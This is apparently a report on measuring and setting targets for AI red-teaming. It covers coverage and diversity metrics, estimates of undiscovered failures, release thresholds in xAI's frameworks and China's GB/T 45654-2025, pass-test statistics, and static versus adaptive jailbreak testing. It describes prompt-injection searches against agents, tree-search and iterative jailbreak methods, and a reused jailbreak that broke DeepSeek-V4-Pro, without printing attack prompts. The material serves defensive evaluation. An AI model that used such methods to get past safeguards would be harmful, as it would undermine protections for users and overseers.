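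Spreading tests evenly may not help much in finding failures. Sorokin and colleagues sent malicious requests to six models and chose the requests in four ways: at random, with a design that covered combinations of four values, with ASTRAL, and with a search that built new tests from the most successful earlier ones. ASTRAL found more failures than the random and combination methods on only two of the six models, and otherwise the three were about equal. The search had on average 2.2 times the failure rate of the best alternative. Unlike random choice, though, a covering design guarantees that testers have not forgotten a language or a surface.

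### Cells tried, broken and repaired

A cell can count as covered because testers tried it, because an attack there succeeded, or because the developer has repaired it. Shihab and Afrin (2026) separate these three meanings in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*. They tested models that score steps of mathematical reasoning, but the distinction also applies to chatbots.

Coverage can count either the attacks testers tried or the attacks that succeeded, and the choice can reverse the meaning of a result. If a bank's testers report 98 percent coverage of an agent's tools, they were thorough if they mean the tools they tried, but the agent is in serious trouble if they mean the tools through which they broke in. He, Mitra and colleagues (2026) report that *ASPIRE*, a Google tool that looks for prompt injections, covered 98.4 percent of tools and 100 percent of the environments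 in which an attacker could plant text. They calculated coverage from successful attacks, so the high figures mean that the tool is good at finding weaknesses and that the agents are vulnerable.

Severe weaknesses can remain after most cells have been repaired. Shihab and Afrin simulated a grid that also had 576 cells, each with a known severity, and ran a search that found and repaired cells. At 55 percent coverage, the worst remaining weakness had 95 percent of the original maximum severity, and it was still there at 82 percent coverage. At 96 percent coverage, the worst remaining severity was 62 percent of the maximum. The share of repaired cells can limit the average severity, but they prove that no formula based on that share alone can limit the worst case, because the last unrepaired cell may be the most severe.

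A worst-case guarantee requires a measure of distance between attacks. Suppose every possible attack is within distance r of a tested one, and severity changes by at most L per unit of distance. If no tested attack has a severity above ε after repair, then no possible attack has a severity above ε + L × r. Nobody knows L or r for attacks in ordinary language, where changing a single word can change whether a model refuses. Shihab and Afrin acknowledge that their grid of attack types does not provide such a guarantee, because two attacks in the same cell can differ greatly in meaning.

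### Variety among the failures

Twenty successful attacks may all exploit the same weakness. He and colleagues therefore count a success as new only if it differs from earlier ones in its consequence, its method or the place where the attacker planted the text. They also measure how evenly the successes spread over the categories. If p₁ to p_K are the shares of the successes that fall into each of K categories, the two measures are

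normalised entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p_K ln p_K) / ln K

Simpson diversity = 1 − (p₁² + … + p_K²).

Entropy is 1 when all categories are equally common and 0 when only one occurs. Simpson diversity is the chance that two successes drawn at random (with replacement) belong to different categories. If the bank finds 20 successes spread evenly over four attack types, entropy is 1 and Simpson diversity is 0.75. If 17 of them belong to one type and the other three types have one each, the values fall to 0.42 and 0.27. Entropy responds more to rare categories, while Simpson diversity mostly reflects whether a few common ones dominate.

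Low variety can result from the attacker rather than the agent being tested. When Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash ran the attacks, He and colleagues measured an entropy of 0.90 for the consequences, compared with only 0.59 for the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. A bank that used the smaller model might wrongly conclude that its agent had only a few kinds of weakness.

Sorokin and colleagues instead grouped similar failures into clusters and measured the share of clusters that each method reached. On the weak model Mistral 7B, random tests reached 92 percent of clusters and their own search only 82 percent, although the search found more failures. On GPT-5 Chat, which was harder to break, the search reached 98 percent and random tests reached 96 percent. The clusters contain only failures that some method found, so even a score of 100 percent would not account for kinds of failure that every method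 missed.

#### Searches that fill a grid

An ordinary automated attacker tends to produce variants of whatever worked first. MAP-Elites, a search method from 2015, avoids this by keeping the best attack found so far in each cell of a grid. It alters a stored attack, tests the new version, and stores it if it beats the attack already in its cell. Rainbow Teaming applied this method to language models in 2024.

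Later work has shown the limits of the grid. Mitra (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety*, ran such a search on four older models, using a grid of 216 cells defined by attack strategy, encoding and prompt length. The search filled 36 cells and levelled off after about 20 rounds. Some of the remaining cells may be impossible to fill, because the program built its prompts from templates and a template largely fixes the length. A cell could also be filled without the attack succeeding, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not comply with the attack in any cell.

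*T-MAP* (2026) tests attacks on agents across a grid of eight risks and eight attack styles. It also counts distinct sequences of tool calls, because an attacker could fill many cells by repeating the same actions in different styles. On average, about 37 of the 64 cells had a fully successful attack, but the whole search produced only about 22 distinct successful sequences.

Other researchers do not use a fixed grid. *Manifold of Failure* (2026) draws a continuous map of where a model fails, while *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) groups prompts into "species" by the similarity of their text. The testing tool from He and colleagues starts from the agent's tools and data sources and updates a graph of possible attack routes after each test. This approach suits a product like the bank's, whose weak points depend on its particular tools, but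 without a fixed total it is harder to calculate what percentage the tests have covered.

### Why coverage of internal units is a doubtful guide

Programmers often measure code coverage, the share of a program's code that their tests run. Tests cannot reveal a bug in a line they never run, so low coverage is a useful warning. Researchers applied the idea to neural networks by counting how many of a network's internal units, or neurons, respond strongly to at least one test input.

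Neuron coverage rewards the wrong tests of a language model's safety. In *RACC*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added harmless prompts to two sets of harmful ones and calculated five neuron coverage measures on three models. The average of the measures rose by 21.6 percent on one set and 43.3 percent on the other. Adding the same number of successful jailbreaks to the second set raised the average by only 12.9 percent. Any new subject matter activates new patterns in the network, even if it is unrelated to safety. The simplest measure was useless for a different reason: on the first set, it was already at least 99 percent before they added any prompts.

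Wei and colleagues propose tracking only patterns that harmful prompts produce. They extract these patterns from a sample of 100 harmful prompts and count how many the tests activate, alone and in combination. Successful jailbreaks raised this measure by 17.9 percent on the second set, while harmless prompts raised it by 0.8 percent on the first. That is a clear improvement, but the models were small and old, and the result depends on which harms the sample includes. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which a bank that rents its model does not have.

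### Estimating what testers have not found

A discovery curve plots the number of different failure types found against the number of attempts. When it flattens, testers are finding few new types. But Mitra's search levelled off because it ran out of strategies and encodings to combine, and a tester with other ideas could have continued. In ordinary software, too, it is unclear whether finding flaws leaves fewer to find. *SoK* (2026) cites one study that found no clear depletion in mature programs and another that found a decline in the OpenBSD operating system after years of audits.

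Capture-recapture comes from ecology, where researchers mark the animals they catch and count how many turn up in a second catch. Suppose one of the bank's teams finds 20 types of failure and another finds 15, with 10 in common. The second team found half of the first team's types, so its 15 are probably about half of all types. This suggests a total of 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together the teams have found 25, which leaves about five undiscovered.

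This assumes that the teams work independently and that all types are equally easy to find. Two teams that use the same public list of jailbreaks will find many of the same types, which makes the estimated total too small. Obvious failures that every team finds have the same effect. Using different tools helps. *HoF-Bench* (2026), which tested whether language models could rediscover known software flaws, found more flaws when it divided the same number of passes among different models, because the models missed partly different flaws.

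#### The Good–Turing estimate

For a decision on release, the chance of meeting an unknown type of failure may matter more than the number of unknown types. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Alan Turing devised an estimate of this chance while working to break the German Enigma cipher, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. The estimate is the number of types seen exactly once divided by the total number of observations. It uses types seen once because they are the best evidence of how many rare types exist. If the bank has recorded 200 failures, and 18 of them are each the only one of their type, the chance that the next failure will be a new type is about 18/200, or 9 percent.

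The 9 percent is the chance that the next failure is of a new type, and most attempts do not produce a failure. If the 200 failures came from 4,000 attempts, the chance that the next attempt reveals a new type is about 18/4,000, or 0.45 percent. An attacker who drew attacks the same way would still have a 74 percent chance of finding at least one new type in 300 attempts.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, recommend the estimate for software releases because on average it errs on the side of caution. A single estimate can still be too low. In their simulation of 20 equally common bugs, 50 observations gave an average estimate of 8.1 percent, against a true value of 7.7 percent, but the estimate was at least as high as the true value in only 57 percent of runs. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025)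 quotes a general limit on the error, which works out to 36 percentage points in either direction for 200 observations at 95 percent confidence. Typical errors are much smaller, but guaranteeing an error of no more than five points would take about 10,000 observations.

The estimate also depends on how testers define a type and whether they replay attacks. If they treat every failure as its own type, the estimate is 100 percent. If they replay each of the 18 rare attacks once and all succeed again, every type has now occurred at least twice, and the estimate falls to zero even though the testers have learned nothing about unknown failures. Red teams routinely replay successful attacks, so testers should calculate the estimate from independent attempts only.

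A more basic objection is that attackers do not sample the way testers do. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point out that the formula's meaning depends on who produces the observations. It estimates what a machine would find next if the machine generates random inputs, and what the next user would encounter if the observations come from ordinary users. Attackers look for weaknesses deliberately and share what works. A failure type that makes up one in a thousand of the testers' findings could account for most real attacks a day after someone posts it online. The estimate can help a team decide whether more testing of the same kind is worthwhile, but it does not measure the risk from a determined attacker.

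### How coverage and success rates can mislead

A low attack success rate may come from tests that are too narrow. He et al. tried two published attack methods that improve the wording of planted instructions but keep the user's task and the attacker's goal fixed. Against agents running on Gemini 3.7 Flash, these methods succeeded at most 0.7 percent of the time. ASPIRE, which also chooses the goal, the hiding place and the user's request, succeeded in 16 to 54 percent of its tests, depending on the attacking model and the type of agent. Because ASPIRE could pick easier goals, these figures don't measure how much better it is as an attacker. But they show that agents can have many weaknesses outside the fixed scenarios, even when attacks within those scenarios almost never succeed.

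High coverage can be equally misleading when the tests are shallow. In the T-MAP experiments, three sets of attacks each covered all 64 cells of the grid. With one prompt per cell, 1.9 percent of the attacks fully succeeded. With 300 prompts and no learning from earlier results, the best attacks succeeded in 10.0 percent of cells. With 300 prompts that the search adapted to the agent's behaviour, the best attacks succeeded in 57.8 percent.

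Success rate and coverage can also rank attackers differently. When He and colleagues limited their tool to following up on its initial ideas, it succeeded in 45.5 percent of tests and found 24 distinct weaknesses. When they limited it to exploring new ideas, it succeeded in only 40.0 percent of tests but found 81 weaknesses. The full tool, which did both, succeeded in 52.4 percent of tests and found 96 weaknesses. A team choosing between the two limited versions by success rate alone would pick the one that found less than a third as many weaknesses.

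With a fixed number of attempts, testers have to trade breadth against depth because, as Freenor and colleagues note, every repeated attack takes the place of a new one. The bank could use its 5,760 attempts to test each of the 576 cells ten times or each of the 48 pairwise cells 120 times. If attacks on a weakness succeed one time in fifty, ten tries have an 18 percent chance of exposing it and 120 tries have a 91 percent chance. If such weaknesses were spread evenly over the grid, the bank would find more than twice as many with the broad plan, because the deep plan leaves eleven-twelfths of the cells untested. If the bank knows where a successful attack would do the most damage, it can test those cells more often. It should publish the number of tries per cell alongside its coverage.

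## Where numerical targets come from and what it takes to meet them

The invented bank measured an attack success rate of 5 percent and now has to decide whether that is low enough for release. A safety framework from the American developer xAI and a Chinese national standard both contain limits of about that size. Those limits apply to how often a system may answer questions it should refuse, which is different from how often a determined attacker succeeds.

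### xAI's limit of 1 in 20

xAI makes the Grok models and now also does business as SpaceXAI. xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025), published in February of that year, gave example limits for tests of capability and honesty, such as 15 percent on a test of practical virology. The company had yet to choose the actual values, and the draft had no limit on how often Grok could answer dangerous questions.

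That limit appeared in August, in xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025). To deploy a system, xAI required it to answer less than 5 percent of restricted questions about biology and chemistry. xAI had developed the test, which also includes harmless questions, with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. It kept the rule in the next version, the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated December 30. Both documents also set a limit of 50 percent for dishonest answers on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. xAI gave no reason for either number where it set them, and the tenfold gap suggests that it did not regard 5 percent as a general standard of safety.

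Critics objected that xAI had not said whether jailbreaks counted. The answer could decide whether a system passes. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (November 2025) gives results for the input filter, which checks a request before the model answers it. The filter missed 3 percent of restricted biology requests and none of the chemistry requests. When testers added what xAI calls prompt injection (probably text meant to fool the filter), it missed 20 percent in biology and 12 percent in chemistry.

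The model can still refuse a request that gets past the filter. The filter missed 20% of the biology requests with injections, so the model would have to refuse more than three-quarters of those to keep the whole system's attack success rate below 1 in 20 (0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05). The card does not give this combined rate. Readers cannot calculate it by multiplying the filter's miss rate by the model's usual answer rate, because wording that gets past the filter may also make the model less likely to refuse.

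The critics also complained that a fixed set of questions does not show whether a user can find a universal jailbreak. They wanted xAI to have people attack the safeguards and to plan for detecting and blocking new jailbreaks.

The 1-in-20 rule also covered only biology and chemistry, so none of the following results could break it. Grok 4.1 answered 5 to 7 percent of the harmful requests in xAI's general test, depending on whether it reasoned before answering. xAI disclosed in the Grok 4.1 model card that its earlier results covered only English prompts, because of an error in the test settings. In April 2026, xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reported a 33 percent attack success rate on AgentDojo, a test of prompt injection against agents, up from at most 5 percent for Grok 4.1.

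xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), the version that took effect on June 30, no longer includes the numerical limit. xAI now releases a model only if it considers the risks acceptable. It looks at risk tiers, safety margins and test results, and the final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". xAI does not explain in the document why it removed the limit.

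xAI may still use numerical limits internally. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), from August, cites the June framework and reports that the model scored below its "safety thresholds" for dangerous knowledge. Neither document states those thresholds. With its safeguards off, Grok 4.6 answered 90 percent of the questions in WMDP-Bio, a test of hazardous biological knowledge, correctly. The February 2025 draft had suggested 65 percent as an example limit for that test. Either the limit has risen a good deal or xAI had meant the earlier one to apply with safeguards on.

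Removing the rule did not necessarily make Grok easier to misuse. According to the August card, Grok 4.6 refused every dangerous request in xAI's internal biology and chemistry tests. It complied with 0.04 percent of a standard set of jailbreaks, 1.0 percent of longer attacks and 3.9 percent of the attacks in StrongREJECT, a public test. These rates are all under 5 percent, but without a published limit, nobody outside the company can tell what result would have stopped the release.

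### China's national standard

GB/T 45654-2025 has applied since November 1, 2025 to generative AI services for the public, mainly those that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University produced an English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026).

The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern violations of "socialist core values", from inciting people to overthrow the socialist system to promoting pornography, and nine concern discrimination. The other 14 cover commercial violations (such as copyright infringement), harm to other people's rights, and wrong or useless answers in sensitive services such as medicine. The standard has no separate category for helping someone build a weapon, though some cases would presumably fall under terrorism.

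Providers write three banks of questions, update them at least monthly and test the model on random samples:

| Bank | Minimum size | Minimum for each risk or topic | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that might produce harmful content | 2,000 | 50 for each of the 17 political and discrimination risks, 20 for each of the other 14 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 checked by software | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
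| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 20 for each of the 17 risks | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 20 for each topic, such as China's history, gender or health | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The third test measures over-refusal, so a provider cannot pass by making the model refuse everything that sounds political. The 90 percent requirement applies to the model's output before any further processing, so adding an output filter does not help a provider meet it. The bank, by contrast, tested its agent with the filter on.

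The "T" in the standard's number marks it as recommended rather than mandatory. The 90 percent requirement is in the main text, but the sizes of the banks and samples and the two refusal limits appear only in an appendix marked "for Reference". On refusals, the main text requires only that the model refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously invite illegal content, and answer all others. The standard is meant to support official filing and registration, so a provider that has to file its service has a practical reason to follow the appendix too. CSET considers it unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter measures, given the fierce competition and rapid releases in the Chinese industry.

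The refusal test doesn't include an attacker who rewords a question after a refusal or repeats it fifty times, so a service could refuse 98 percent of the questions in its bank and still fail against the first competent jailbreak. Providers must monitor inputs for injection and other attacks and deal with the problems they find, but the standard sets no limit on how often such attacks may succeed.

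### Conditions without a pass mark

European and Californian rules leave developers to choose their own thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, quotes both. Developers who sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could cause a catastrophe. These thresholds help determine when a model is dangerous enough to need strong safeguards, but not how often someone may get past those safeguards.

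Most of the twelve developers whose policies METR compared describe that second condition in words rather than numbers. Google DeepMind accepts its safeguards if the evidence suggests they have reduced the added likelihood of severe harm to "an acceptable level". In April 2026, Google DeepMind (2025) added "tracked capability levels" to its framework, and these levels also concern what models can do. Microsoft defends qualitative capability thresholds because they allow flexibility while the assessment of these risks is still developing.

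Anthropic's policy at the time, since replaced, came closer to describing a real attack. Its testers had to show that attackers with realistic access and resources were "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit" help that greatly increased their ability to cause a catastrophe. A fixed set of questions cannot show this. But the developer still has to decide what "highly unlikely" and "consistently" mean.

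Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, developers choose a measure of effectiveness and a threshold for each safeguard, so a filter for questions about viruses could have a much stricter limit than a filter for insults. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet legal requirements, instead describes "a holistic judgment" that takes account of the remaining risk and a safety margin. One sentence about the remaining risk is almost identical to a sentence in xAI's framework of June 2026. Both documents follow the EU's Code of Practice, which may help explain why xAI's new text resembles OpenAI's more than xAI's own earlier framework.

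Using one fixed number for every release has two problems. Developers can train a model to pass a known test without making it much safer, and a limit chosen for one product may be wrong for the next. But without a limit set before the test, a company that wants to release a model can call almost any result acceptable. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) criticises frameworks that lack quantitative thresholds, independent audits or clear authority over decisions. OpenAI's method of setting a threshold for each safeguard would address much of this criticism if the company published each threshold before the test.

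Official guidance in the United States does not set a numerical target either. Both xAI and OpenAI refer to the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the federal standards agency. The framework is voluntary and lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate.

The industry consortium MLCommons uses grades instead of a single pass mark. Its AILuminate benchmark sends hazardous prompts to a chatbot and grades it from Poor to Excellent. Grades below Excellent depend on how the chatbot's share of unsafe answers compares with that of a reference system. A company can use these relative grades to choose between chatbots, but not to determine whether the better one is safe enough for its purpose. Changing the reference system could also change a chatbot's grade even if the chatbot stayed the same.

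### Is there a general rule of five percent?

No law, standard or joint industry commitment appears to set "under five percent" as a general limit on attack success. xAI's limit covered only its own questions about biology and chemistry. The Chinese standard applies a 5 percent limit both to answering questions that should be refused and to refusing questions that should be answered. It also has a rule unrelated to attacks, which requires providers to reject a source of training data if more than 5 percent of its sampled content is illegal or "unhealthy". People may choose 5 percent simply because it is a convenient round number. It is also a conventional significance level in statistics, but that gives it no special meaning here, because a significance level is an accepted chance of a false alarm rather than an accepted amount of harm.

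A general limit of 5 percent would also have been hard to meet. For *Proprietary Problems* (2026), the network equipment maker Cisco tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI with attacks that ran over several turns of conversation. Every model would have exceeded the limit, since the lowest attack success rate was 7.89 percent, for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite.

Cisco recommends a release gate that stops a deployment if attack success rates rise by 3 percentage points for the most important attack methods and types of content. This can catch an update that damages a safeguard, but it doesn't limit the starting rate or the total increase over several updates. Five updates that each raised the rate by 2 points would all pass, adding 10 points in total. A company that uses this rule therefore also needs a fixed ceiling on the rate.

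### What a pass proves

Even when a limit is suitable, the test of whether a model meets it can be poor. In the Chinese refusal test, a model passes with 15 failures in a sample of 300 questions, or exactly 5 percent. Its true failure rate is the share it would answer if asked every forbidden question the sample represents, and that may be higher or lower than 5 percent.

If the questions are a random sample and the model's failures are independent of each other, the chance that a model with a true failure rate p passes is

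P(pass) = Σ (from k = 0 to 15) C(300, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(300 − k).

Each term is the chance of exactly k failures, and C(300, k) is the number of ways to choose which k questions fail. The table compares this rule with a stricter one that allows at most eight failures.

| True failure rate | Chance of passing with up to 15 failures | Chance of passing with up to 8 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | over 99% | 85% |
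| 3% | 98% | 45% |
| 4% | 85% | 15% |
| 5% | 57% | 3% |
| 6% | 28% | under 1% |
| 8% | 3% | under 1% |

A model with a true failure rate of exactly 5 percent passes the Chinese test a little over half the time. If a model fails 15 times, its true rate could plausibly be as high as 7.6 percent. This is the upper 95 percent confidence limit, because a model with any higher true rate would have less than a 5 percent chance of failing 15 times or fewer.

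To claim with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is under 5 percent, a tester can accept at most eight failures in 300 tests, an observed rate of 2.7 percent. If the true rate were 5 percent, the chance of eight or fewer failures would be 3.4 percent. The chance of nine or fewer would be 6.5 percent, which is too high for 95 percent confidence.

The stricter rule also rejects many models that meet the target. A model with a true rate of 3 percent would fail more often than not. If testers increased the sample to about 650 questions, the same model would have an 80 percent chance of passing a test that still gave 95 percent confidence. A provider that wants a strict rule with few false alarms has to test with more questions or build a model whose rate is well below the limit.

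#### When there are no failures

The calculation is simpler if nothing goes wrong. A model with a true failure rate p gets through n questions without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. For 95 percent confidence that the rate is below p, this probability must be no more than 0.05, which gives

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

A limit of 5 percent requires 59 questions without a failure, a limit of 1 percent requires 299, 0.1 percent about 3,000 and 0.01 percent about 30,000. As a rule of thumb, the number of questions needed is about 3 divided by the limit.

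Small tests therefore provide little evidence that a system meets a strict limit. The bank's test found two successful attacks in 40 scenarios, so the true rate could be about 15 percent. If it had found none, the true rate could still have been 7 percent.

#### Results for single risks

The same problem affects each risk in the Chinese standard. If a model refuses all 20 questions on one risk, its true failure rate for that risk could still be 14 percent. The actual test may include even fewer questions on a risk. A random sample of 300 from a bank of 500 would include only about 12 on a risk with the minimum of 20, and a model that correctly refuses all 12 could still have a failure rate of 22 percent.

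Worse, the pass mark applies to the whole sample. A model could answer all 12 forbidden questions about terrorism, refuse nearly everything else and still pass, since the test allows 15 failures. The content test has the same weakness. A risk with 50 questions in a bank of 2,000 would contribute about 25 to a sample of 1,000, so a model could fail every question on four such risks and just reach 90 percent. A provider can prevent this by setting a separate limit for each serious risk, but must then ask far more questions about each one.

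#### Repeated tests and related questions

Providers could also pass by repeating the test. A model with a true failure rate of 6 percent has a 28 percent chance of passing the refusal test. If its provider could draw a new sample after each failed test, the chance of at least one pass in five tests would be about 80 percent. To prevent this, testers should fix the number of tests in advance and report all of them. Requiring a model to pass several tests creates the opposite problem. A model exactly at the limit for both refusals and over-refusals will pass both tests only about a third of the time, if the results are independent.

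All these figures depend on the two assumptions, and test banks often violate them. Suppose the 300 questions are 60 questions, each worded five ways. A model that fails on one wording will often fail on the others. If the correlation within each group is 0.5, the sample contains about as much information as 300 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 100 independent questions. A measured failure rate of 5 percent would then be compatible with a true rate of about 10 percent.

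Random sampling from a bank also doesn't measure how the model handles questions unlike those in the bank. The Chinese standard suggests that providers use a bank of test questions to improve the model and then test it again. If they used the same questions for the official assessment, a high score could mean only that the model had learned those questions. New questions each month help, provided that they are more than rewordings of old ones. The confidence limits don't account for errors by the judge. They also don't describe an adaptive attacker's chances of success, unless the test samples similar attacks with the same number of tries.

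### Deriving a target from the risk

A company can choose a limit by working backwards from the harm it is willing to accept. If it expects N attacks in a year, a share s of them succeed and each success does harm H on average, the expected harm is N × s × H. If L is the most harm it will accept in a year, the highest tolerable success rate is

s = L / (N × H).

The number of attacks matters as much as the success rate. If a system faces 10,000 attacks a day, a 5 percent success rate means 500 successes a day, or more than 180,000 a year. If it faces 100 attacks a year, the same rate means five successes.

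The three invented cases below show how far apart reasonable targets can be. For the weapons case, suppose that one success in 1,000 leads to an attack that causes $1 billion in damage, a figure OpenAI uses in defining severe harm. The average harm per success is then $1 million. An accepted loss of $10,000 a year corresponds to a 1 in 100,000 chance of such an attack in a given year.

| | Rude text from a shop's chatbot | Customer data from the bank's agent | Help with a weapon |
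|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks per year | 3,650,000 | 20,000 | 100 |
| Average harm per success | $0.10 | $500 | $1 million |
| Accepted harm per year | $50,000 | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| Highest tolerable success rate | 13.7% | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| Tests without a failure needed for 95% confidence | 21 | 598 | about 30,000 |

A 5 percent limit would be stricter than the shop needs, but ten times too high for the bank and 500 times too high for the developer worried about weapons.

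The inputs are uncertain, especially for rare disasters. If the developer underestimates the number of serious attackers by a factor of ten, its limit will be ten times too high. It should calculate the limit under a range of assumptions and choose one near the strict end. People who object to weighing deaths against money can instead set a maximum probability of a disaster directly, as the example does with 1 in 100,000, and calculate the allowed success rate from that.

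N and s must use the same unit. If N is the number of attackers and each makes ten attempts, s must be the share of attackers who succeed within ten attempts. The formula also treats the success rate and the number of attacks as fixed, but a published universal jailbreak would raise both. The company therefore needs both a low starting success rate and a way to notice and block new methods.

#### The cost of over-refusal

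The formula so far considers only attacks. A company also has to count the harmless requests that its safeguards block. If there are M harmless requests, a share r of them are refused and each refusal costs C, the total cost is

N × s × H + M × r × C.

Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 attacks and a million harmless requests a day. A stricter filter would lower the attack success rate from 5 to 1 percent but raise the over-refusal rate from 0.5 to 2 percent. It would prevent 400 successful attacks a day and block 15,000 more harmless requests. The stricter filter is worthwhile if a successful attack does more than 37.5 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. An attack that extracts somebody's bank records very likely does that much harm, but one that only gets the chatbot to produce an insult is unlikely to.

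Equal percentage limits can therefore allow very different numbers of errors. With the same traffic, the two 5 percent limits in the Chinese refusal tests would allow 500 forbidden answers and 50,000 wrongful refusals a day.

Strict safeguards disrupt less legitimate use when they apply to a narrow subject. xAI's August 2025 framework described filters that targeted only particular steps in making biological and chemical weapons. Few customers ask about those steps for legitimate reasons, so a developer can accept a high over-refusal rate there without annoying most users. It can also give vetted researchers separate access. Applying an equally strict filter to every mention of biology would block students and doctors.

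#### Meeting a limit that is too strict to test

Thirty thousand independent, realistic attacks on weapons safeguards would be very expensive, and a single success would mean testing still more. A developer with such a strict target has to rely partly on measures outside the test. Suppose it monitors accounts and stops nine out of ten successful attackers before they get enough help to be dangerous. This cuts the average harm per success by a factor of ten, so the tolerable success rate rises from 0.01 to 0.1 percent. Testers would then need about 3,000 attacks without a success. They would also have to test the monitoring, because the calculation depends on it.

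To address the theft of account data, the bank could restrict the message tool to registered addresses, the repair it already prefers. This would be easier than running 598 scenarios and hoping that none succeeds. An engineer can check the code that enforces the restriction, and the testers can concentrate on ways around it, such as tricking the agent into registering a new address.

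## Automated tests of models and agents

Tests of this size need software, because few teams could run the bank's 598 scenarios by hand and nobody could run 30,000. An automated test has four parts: a list of attack goals, a generator that turns each goal into attacks, the target system and a judge. In garak, for example, the probes are the generator and the detectors are the judge.

In a static test, every model gets the same attacks, which makes it easy to compare models or versions. A low success rate shows only that the target resists those attacks. An adaptive test is closer to what a real attacker does, but the result depends on how good the attacking software is and how many tries it gets. In addition, no two models face exactly the same attacks in an adaptive test.

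### Tests with fixed prompts

Scale AI, a company that tests models for developers and public bodies, sent 1,849 prompts about cyber misuse to six models in September 2026. People wrote the prompts to cover eight things an attacker might need, such as reconnaissance or data theft, and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate, which makes 160 combinations with fewer than 12 prompts each on average. A language model counted a response as a violation if it served an attack and was specific enough to act on. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) report violations on 44 percent of prompts for the leading open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Every closed model had violations on under 16 percent of prompts, and the best two on under 1 percent.

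Scale's graders score each request before they read the response, because a dangerous answer can make an innocent question look malicious. They then score the response by what the user would still need to cause harm. A user who gets working code needs only a target, while one who gets an explanation must also write the code. The two scores together determine severity, so successes don't all carry the same weight. A working scanner is a medium finding if the user asked to check their own code and a critical one if the user named a victim. The graders also count refusing a legitimate request as a failure, and they write four versions of a request on the same topic to see whether the model grows more cautious as the risk rises.

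Oathout and colleagues warn that attackers split a job into pieces that each look harmless, so the researchers score whole conversations. But the 1,849 prompts were single messages, so the published percentages do not cover this tactic.

Fixed prompts can also measure how a model behaves when nobody tries to bypass its safeguards. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 describes a test in which a coding agent received 61 malicious requests, such as requests to write malware, and 61 legitimate ones on sensitive subjects, ten times each. Opus 5 refused 89.0 percent of the malicious requests and helped with 99.8 percent of the legitimate ones. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 92.4 percent of the malicious requests but helped with only 91.6 percent of the legitimate ones. Even without jailbreaks, both models would exceed a 5 percent limit on harmful compliance. Anthropic ran the test without the additional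 safeguards that its products may have.

A model can also refuse every direct harmful request and still have almost no resistance to attack. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, for FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies AI safeguards. The model refused every direct request for help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or terrorism, but three simple jailbreaks succeeded on 98 to 100 percent of requests in every domain. The jailbreaks took about 15, 45 and 150 minutes of work.

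The quickest of the three was a jailbreak that someone had posted on social media for the model's predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked on the new model unchanged. A static test that included known jailbreaks of the previous version would have caught this before release. Catching jailbreaks before release matters more for an open-weight model, because the developer cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded.

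### Attackers that adapt

Researchers who tailored their attacks to published defences have broken many that had reported success rates near zero. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, compared static and adaptive attacks on three Anthropic models: Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1. The study used 7,826 harmful requests and four kinds of attack:

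- Static templates disguise the request in one of six fixed ways, such as an encoding or a role-play.
- Persuasion rewrites the request once to give it a plausible justification, without seeing the target's reply.
- Iterative rewriting reads each refusal and tries again, up to 12 times in each of eight parallel streams.
- Tree search keeps the most promising prompts, up to four at each of three levels, and writes three variants of each. It can therefore send about 36 prompts per request at most.

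An open model without safety training wrote the attacks. Five judge models from different companies then checked each apparent success, which counted only if at least four agreed.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 (%) | Fable 5 (%) | Fable 5.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static templates | 0.17 | 0.04 | not run |
| Persuasion | 3.00 | 0.42 | 7.63 |
| Iterative rewriting | 7.66 | 4.70 | not run |
| Tree search | 8.52 | 5.02 | 8.75 |

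The iterative attack covered only some of the subject areas, so its rates are less reliable than the others. A whole tree search counts as one attempt while each template counts separately, but this difference does not explain the gap in success rates. Even if all 80 template successes against Opus 4.8 came from different requests, the six templates together would have worked on only 1.0 percent of requests, compared with 8.5 percent for tree search.

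The two attacks that respond to refusals produced 76 percent of the confirmed successes against Opus 4.8 and 92 percent of those against Fable 5. Adding persuasion raises the shares to 94 and 97 percent. A developer who tested only the templates would have concluded that both models were almost impossible to jailbreak.

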